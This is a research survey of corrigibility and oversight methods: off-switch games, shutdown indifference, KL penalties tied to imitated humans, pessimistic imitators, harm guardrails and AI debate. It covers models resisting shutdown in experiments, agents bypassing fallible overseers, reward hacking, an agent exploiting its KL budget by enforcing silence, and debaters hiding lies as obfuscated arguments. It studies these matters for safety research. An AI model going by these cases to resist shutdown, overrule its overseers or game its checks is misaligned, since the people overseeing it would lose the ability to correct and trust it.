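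Testing for improvement may not be enough if the agent can also make itself more complex. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers a learner that fits curves to data and can switch to a more flexible family of curves whenever this raises its immediate utility. If flexibility can grow without limit, the learner loses any general guarantee that its predictions will hold up on new data, even though each switch may look like progress. The portfolio optimizer had the same problem, but this agent keeps adding quantities to estimate. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

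Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the measure of utility that the designers chose to test, and it holds only if the agent cannot alter the test, the data behind it or the record of how much risk it has used. Everitt and colleagues' ideal agent doesn't need to be restricted in this way, because it can be trusted to rewrite any part of itself.

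## The off-switch game with a fallible human and a fallible machine

Everitt and colleagues' perfect optimizer protects its goal even if the designers chose the wrong one. It may also resist shutdown, since a machine that is off achieves almost nothing. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper, which also required that a corrigible agent not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and that it keep its shutdown mechanism working as it changes. A year later, other researchers proved that an ideal agent can have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Their proof assumes a human who never errs, and the result can fail if either the human or the machine makes small errors.

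### A robot that is unsure of its goal

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how probable its possible values are. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

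A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Without the human, the robot can get only the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. The advantage of waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Theorem 1 of the paper states that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U might be above 0 and might be below it.

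Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 8, and waiting has an expected value of 9 because the human stops the action when it would do harm. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the expected values are 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for waiting, so it still waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. If lightning hit the switch at random instead, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

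### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability e. In the example, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e,

so the robot waits only if e is below 0.1. If it is 99% sure, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e and the limit falls to 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it believes itself to be. However reliable the human is, short of perfection, a sufficiently confident robot will bypass them.

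The human's two kinds of mistake affect the robot's decision by different amounts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. Let v be the chance that the human vetoes a good action and b the chance that they approve a bad one. In the example, waiting avoids an average loss of 1 − b and forgoes an average gain of 9v, so the robot waits if 1 − b > 9v. It will therefore defer to someone who misses half of all harmful actions but vetoes only 5% of good ones, and bypass someone who catches every harmful action but vetoes 12% of good ones.

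When the possible harm is larger, the robot defers to humans who make more mistakes. If it assigns a 99% chance to gaining 10 and a 1% chance to losing 500 instead of 10, it defers to a human who is wrong up to about a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. With β = 5, the human errs 12% of the time when U is +10 or −10, but only 0.005% of the time when it is +50 or −50. A robot that is 90% sure would bypass this human in the first case and wait in the second. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

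Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random, and the first is what it gains because they don't.

This model is favourable to deference, because real people can also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The same paper describes a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

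Designers could make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain, but in the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and serve its user less well, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### A machine that makes mistakes

A robot with accurate beliefs serves people best, on average, if it bypasses those who are too unreliable. This is dangerous when the robot's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time and the robot is 99% sure that its actions are good, when in fact half of them are harmful. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it acts, even though acting is actually worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 4.5.

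Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) and Ryan Carey (2018) pointed out that deference can fail when the robot's model is wrong. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses this point to object to the whole approach. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right goal. If people can send misleading signals, designers must instead give the robot the right initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

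In Neth's example, an assistant can book a hotel for a user called Alice or ask her first. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are always right. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking. Answers can mislead because the assistant mishears them, or because people lie about what they want, sometimes even to themselves.

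The theorem about free information still holds here, but it doesn't help Alice, because it applies to an agent that hears an answer and then chooses freely, whereas deferring means doing what she says. If 2% of her answers were misleading, an assistant that was free to choose would lose nothing by asking, but it would book the hotel even if she said no.

Neth also argues that some agents won't value learning. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes avoid free information, as do some agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so real agents will at best approximate it, and an agent that knows this may rationally turn down information.

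In the running example, suppose the human never errs, but the robot thinks that with probability d it will misprocess the answer and do the opposite of what it should. Listening is then worth 9 − 10d, the same as when a perfect robot waits for a human who errs with probability d, so the robot has just as much reason to bypass the human. This problem disappears if the human's answer takes effect automatically, but misleading answers then matter more.

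Neth accepts that AI agents might defer in nearly all cases, but replies that one failure could be irreversible and that nobody has given a good reason to think failures would be rare. The calculations above suggest that failures would be concentrated where the agent estimates a low risk of harm, so the accuracy of that estimate matters a great deal.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

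Deference can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the human and the AI assistant different information. In one example, the assistant has some code that would delete files on the human's computer. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values for both of them:

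| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human's best answers stay the same and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other strategy does as well, so the best assistant for a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the off switch.

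Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, as in the original game. But moving closer to that condition can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. The human is still better off with the extra information, because the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

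That benefit depends on the human understanding what the assistant's behaviour reveals. In the file-deletion game, the human can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. If people ignore such clues, extra information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep them less informed. This matters because Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other. They also prove that finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard.

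If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. In the file-deletion game, it only has to tell the human which type of code it has. The human then runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 2. But when communication is more limited, allowing the assistant one more possible message can, in some games, change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

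### Ranking deference above the task

Other designs reward deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five scores, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones.

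For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 250, 102, 101, 100 and 1. On the first score, the agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, so waiting gains 500 points over acting. Acting could recover at most 322 of these: 202 for truthfulness, 100 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. Waiting also leaves the switch usable, so acting can't score higher on the second. The agent therefore waits, regardless of its beliefs about the human or its private information.

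Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and otherwise does its task as well as it can. This restores the guarantee that fallible humans and private information removed, but it can lead to worse outcomes. In the earlier example, an agent that waits for a human who errs 30% of the time gets 6 instead of 8. It would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. The agent defers even to an unreliable human, but the proof that it is beneficial assumes a human who presses the switch whenever the evidence favours it.

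The single-round guarantee tolerates some error. The probability of a violation is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where each Δ is the margin by which one safety score outweighs what ranks below it. With the weights above, and a full penalty for any irreversible step, the margins are 178, 82 and 80. A planning error of one point then allows at most a 3% chance of a violation.

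Model error is harder to control. The paper's abstract describes scores learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A small mean-squared error still allows a large error in a rare history. If the learned total is right in 999,999 of a million equally likely histories and wrong by 400 points in the other, the mean-squared error is only 0.16, but the agent could still prefer acting to waiting in that one history.

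Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, but the conditions are strict. Each margin must exceed a bound on what later rounds could add or take away. Since the margins come from the same weights as the later rewards, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so later rounds hardly count. The bound on violations then grows more than elevenfold with each round, like the bound Tětek and colleagues found for self-modifying agents. Over five rounds, it is more than 16,000 times as large as for one. The accompanying guarantee of net benefit over several rounds allows no error. A better proof might relax these conditions, but we can learn little about long tasks from this one.

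### Making an agent indifferent to when it stops

Under Elliott Thornley's proposal, the agent may prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. If the lengths differ, it has no preference and picks at random when it has to choose between them.

In practice, almost any action leaves some chance of shutdown at every step, so the agent chooses between gambles over how long it will run. Thornley assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. The agent therefore never sacrifices anything to change when shutdown comes, and it doesn't resist if resisting takes time or resources it could have used for its goal.

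Suppose an agent has these options:

| | Value if shutdown comes early | Value if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| Resist | 4 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary maximizer resists because resisting has an expected value of 8.5, compared with 5.5 for allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. Resisting is worse in both columns, so it allows shutdown. This works even if the agent has the wrong goal and the human is unreliable, but only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at each length. The agent can still be reckless. It will steal money if doing so has a higher value at every length, even if the theft makes early shutdown almost certain.

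Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the loss of performance. He discusses an experiment by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delays the end of the game. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. But if the long game offers far more coins, an agent that picks it only half the time misses many of the coins it could have collected. An agent choosing between gambles doesn't have to pick at random, but it still won't give up anything to keep working, even when its owner would want it to.

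Thornley's theorem covers agents that meet the condition exactly. Suppose training falls slightly short and produces an agent that gives weight k to ordinary expected value and 1 − k to the average of the two columns. In the table, this agent resists if k is above 0.25. If resisting lowered its payoff by only 0.1 instead of 1, it would resist if k were above 0.025. A smaller error would therefore be enough to break the guarantee in more capable agents, if they lose less by resisting.

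*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents another method that works with any goal. The transformed agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

Whether such designs are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how strongly other systems would resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the argument that resistance would be widespread is incomplete, because an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm. He also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 language models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 avoided shutdown in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind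 researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. This suggests much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, though none of the tasks involved serious harm.

### Would a roughly corrigible agent correct itself?

In 2017, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued, more optimistically, that an agent that is corrigible enough will help people find and fix its remaining faults, so it should become more corrigible over time. He described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from many starting points. If he is right, designers only need to get close to the ideal.

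*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a version of the argument in which training corrects the agent by rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown. It concludes that no result yet settles whether the basin exists. Tětek and colleagues' result is evidence against it, since their nearly perfect agents can get steadily worse. But in their model nobody can intervene, whereas Christiano's agents help people do so.

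A more direct objection is that the agent's willingness to accept correction may itself be faulty. For example, a robot's actions might be harmful half the time, and the human might err 5% of the time. If the robot is 80% sure of its actions, it waits. It expects the human to veto 23% of its proposals but sees 50% vetoed, which gives it reason to become less confident. If it is 99% sure, it doesn't wait, so it never sees the vetoes that would reveal its mistake. The basin includes every robot that is less than 95% sure of itself. If the human errs 20% of the time, it includes only those that are less than 80% sure. A robot outside the basin could still discover its overconfidence from the results of its actions, but only after doing some of the harm that the off switch was meant to prevent.

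## Penalizing departure from an imitated human

The off-switch designs rely on people to stop an agent that has the wrong goal. Another safeguard is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a person its designers trust. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward, a score that stands in for what its designers want. Because the score is never quite right, designers often subtract from it a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the trusted policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as typical when developers train language models on human feedback, since a model that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

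Designers don't have a formula for a trusted person's policy, so they use a model that imitates people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this substitution can remove most of the protection, even when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

### Measuring the departure

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the trusted person takes it with probability τ(a), the agent's divergence from the person is

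KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

where Σ adds up the terms for all possible actions. The unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

Suppose an office assistant can archive an old file or delete it, and a trusted employee deletes 1% of such files. If the agent deletes half of them, its divergence from the employee is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats.

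If an employee deletes files 1% of the time and the agent always does, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. An agent that never deletes files diverges from the same employee by only 0.01 nats. If the employee never deletes files, the divergence is infinite for any agent that sometimes does. The agent can therefore drop a person's rare habits with little penalty, but it can't add actions the person would never take.

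Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that results when an agent maximizes its average reward minus β times the divergence:

π\*(a) = τ(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Here r(a) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward for deleting is 1 higher than for archiving and β is 0.2, the odds of deleting rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If an employee would have a 1% chance of deleting, that chance becomes 60%, and a one-in-a-million chance becomes 0.015%, but a chance of zero stays zero however high the reward.

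Only that last protection is absolute. If designers cap the divergence at 1 nat instead of penalizing it, the probability of an action can still rise from one in a billion under the trusted policy to about 6%. Limiting total variation distance, which adds up plain differences in probability, does worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the reward. Even a small limit would let the agent delete a few files when the employee never deleted any.

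### Replacing the person with an imitation

Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads, an imitation of it lands heads 0.5% of the time, and a third coin, the agent, copies the imitation exactly. The trusted coin's divergence from the imitation is 0.005 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite. Cohen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that this failure can occur however small the first two divergences are.

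A Bayesian learner ends up with this kind of imitation. If it starts by treating every possible probability of heads as equally likely, then after n tails in a row it gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2), which is 0.5% after 198 tails. Training on human data strongly penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to things people do, but barely penalizes it for leaving a little probability on things they never do.

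More data helps in the coin example because the probability of heads keeps falling. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns new situations, where old data is much less useful.

### The ideal imitator's loophole

Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It gives every computer program that could generate predictions a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The method then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and averages the programs' predictions. No real computer can do this exactly, though it can get closer with more time. The ideal imitator is assumed to have unlimited computing power, but it has only a finite record of what people did.

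Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has never happened before, and measures complexity K by the length of the shortest program that does the job. When E happens, for any target below the maximum expected reward, there is a policy that beats the target and whose divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits.

K(E) is the complexity of recognizing the event, and K(U) is the complexity of the agent's utility function. The number u determines when a search for good policies stops, and d is a constant. A well-chosen target can make u simple, though this may sacrifice a little reward.

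The proof pairs every program p in the imitator's mixture with an altered version, p′, which makes the same predictions as p until E happens and then predicts that the person will follow the reward-seeking policy. The added instruction makes p′ at most Δ bits longer than p, so p′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of p.

Both programs make identical predictions before E, so nothing the imitator observes before then can change that ratio. When E happens, the altered programs therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator must give every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2^Δ, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

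If Δ were 30 bits, for example, the altered programs would hold about a billionth of the weight. The agent could pursue reward for the rest of its life for a total penalty of 30 bits, or 20.8 nats. Over 10,000 actions, that averages 0.003 bits per action. The agent could also imitate people without penalty until a suitable event occurred, then incur all 30 bits at once.

The theorem doesn't show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues rely on other work for that claim, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that fully optimizing an incomplete goal can be arbitrarily bad.

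### Why more data barely helps

The formula for Δ does not include the amount of human data, and more data affects the bound only by making simple events less likely to be new, which raises K(E). By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The proof uses the arrival of particular time steps as events, since some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions.

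The practical danger depends on how often simple new events occur within the agent's lifetime, since an agent that runs for a million steps never reaches step 10¹⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets don't include. They conclude that designers who plan to restrain an agent this way should not "strive to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation".

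Real imitators can also fail in the opposite way. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks imitating experts at robotic tasks became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations. The penalty then pulled the agent hard towards the imitator's poor guesses and made training unstable. Using an imitator that became less certain in unfamiliar situations fixed this, but Theorem 1 depends on that kind of uncertainty.

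### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral simulated a student, and the agent acted as a teacher whose reward depended on how positive another model scored the student's replies to be. Mixtral, which was trained to predict text, also served as the imitator.

A constant penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

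With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern of saying nothing. The student fell silent too, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The imitator then gave silence a high probability, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher also tended toward silence but could not enforce it as reliably.

In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the budget per token, but empty messages stayed about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

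A policy of constant silence can stay within 10 nats of the imitator only if the imitator gives silence a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. The researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the imitator's.

The experiment tests only some steps of the argument. Mixtral does not explicitly perform Bayesian inference, no unprecedented event triggered the silence, and the researchers did not vary the amount of training data. Silence is a simple policy, but its simplicity is not a result of earning a high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the highest-reward policies tend to be simple.

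Later tests of KL penalties give mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model against a flawed judge, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning high scores without the quality they should reflect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model, but that with a reward model trained to score cautiously, the agent did better without one. Neither study separates the effects of errors in the imitation from the effects of too weak a penalty.

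### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the person by posterior weight, and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability.

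Suppose the assistant can now answer an email, forward it or delete it, and has three models of the employee:

| | Weight | Answer | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.735 | 0.255 | 0.010 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

With α = 0.01, all three models are plausible, so the pessimistic imitator asks for help 30% of the time. If model A is the true one, an agent that always takes the same action has these divergences, in nats:

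| Agent's policy | From the employee | From the Bayesian average | From the pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Always forward | 1.61 | 1.37 | 1.61 |
| Always delete | infinite | 4.61 | infinite |

The last column is never lower than the first, and this holds in general by Theorem 4. If the true model is plausible, any agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the real person. This is because the lowest plausible probability of an action cannot exceed the true one, so dividing by it instead of the true probability never makes a ratio in the KL formula smaller.

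The true model stays plausible at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times that model's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The smaller α is, the more models count as plausible and the more often the imitator asks for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so requests become rare but need not stop. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

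In a toy example, the imitator had 531,441 models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was about 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The design also limits what an agent can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that it stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another commenter adds that people might reward a cure for malaria even if it required steps they would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and claim only to offer a route to safe and "decently-superhuman performance".

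### Approximating the pessimist

A more basic objection is that the pessimistic imitator is also an ideal. Computing it over a rich set of models is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it with a language model. One could approximate it by training several networks and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If every network gives deletion a 1% chance in a new situation, the minimum is also 1%, which reopens the loophole.

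The proof also shows how much error the guarantee tolerates. If an approximation of the person overstates the probability of each action by at most a factor of c, the agent's true divergence over m actions can exceed the measured one by up to m ln c. Overstating each probability by 1% can therefore add about 10 nats over 1,000 actions. If the approximation allows something the person would never do, no finite c is large enough. Understating the probabilities is safe but leads the agent to ask for help more often.

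*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that is practical to run. The method picks one of several models at random, draws an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all the models give to that output. If designers assume that s of the models are safe, the method accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

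For example, if one of three models gives an output a probability of 0.3, the others give it 0.0001 and s is 2, the method accepts it only 0.1% of the time. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This guarantee needs no Bayesian calculation, but the method is useful only if the safe models often agree. If each round has a 1% chance of acceptance, ten rounds end without an answer 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), uses the record of rejections to reweight the models and exclude those that seem unsafe.

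*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the argument behind Theorem 1 to the designers' advantage. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. Some programs in the agent's mixture predict that the first occurrence of a simple event will be followed by a reward of −L forever. If L is large enough, these programs pull the agent's expected reward below a fixed threshold, and the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. The agent therefore never triggers a sufficiently simple event until a mentor has done so.

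If those programs have a combined weight of one in a million, L must be about 2 million, and each additional bit of complexity doubles the required value. The agent hands over for this reason on a finite number of steps, but the bound is about 2.8 billion with a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting weight of one in a million on the true environment. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, might build a successor without the same restraint, and is not computable.

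### Blocking actions by their worst plausible harm

The same kind of caution can apply to predictions of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct, though it is not known which. Averaging the theories' predictions can understate the chance of harm, but the highest prediction is never below the correct one. The paper's guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight, selects the plausible ones as the pessimistic imitator does, and blocks an action if any of them gives it too high a chance of harm. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by a plausible theory.

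Suppose three plausible theories have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The weighted average is 1.8%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the maximum, 30%.

The researchers tried this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, where the guardrail is very restrictive. They leave open how to limit this overcaution, how to compute the posterior efficiently, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned estimate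 of harm.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address part of the approximation problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a network to approximate a Bayesian posterior and using it to block actions that it predicts would be harmful. The network's uncertainty is less dangerous than an imitator's because it tends to raise the predicted harm of a new action, which helps to block it. When an imitator is uncertain about a new action, it assigns the action some probability, which the agent can exploit.

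Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce such errors by accident. They prove a bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how training proceeds. The bound does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which may miss a hazard that the data doesn't reveal.

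## AI debate when the debaters have limited computing power

Mentors, guardrails and off switches help only if someone can tell whether a proposed action is good, and people may be unable to judge a system that knows far more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting two AI systems argue about the answer to a question while a person, who may understand much less than either, decides which of them said the most true and useful things. They proved that a weak judge can reach the right answer to very hard questions if the debaters have unlimited computing power. When the debaters' computing power is limited, a liar can win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Later researchers changed the rules and recovered a guarantee for some kinds of argument, and a further proof established limits on what such rules can achieve.

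### What a weak judge can decide

In the original game, each debater states an answer, then they take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Developers would train the debaters by having a model play against itself, as they do for Go. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, including perfect play in any board game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. For every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. Without an opposing debater,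 the judge could only check a single answer and its supporting evidence. That is enough for problems in the class NP, which is widely believed to be smaller than PSPACE.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half that she has miscounted, she splits it the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number. For primes below 10¹⁰⁰, the same debate would take about 333 rounds.

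Bob has the hard part because he must know which half of the count is wrong, and no known method could count the primes among 100-digit numbers in a reasonable time. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only". They noted that no practical system can play optimally, so the debaters' behavior near optimal play is what matters. They hoped that such debaters would still try to be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

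### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater with limited computing power to win, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently. Without knowing the factors, a dishonest debater can argue that the number is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that each contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

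A liar can do something similar with any false claim F. They pick a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then assert both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. The liar can then split each assertion in two in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 assertions is false, so checking one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

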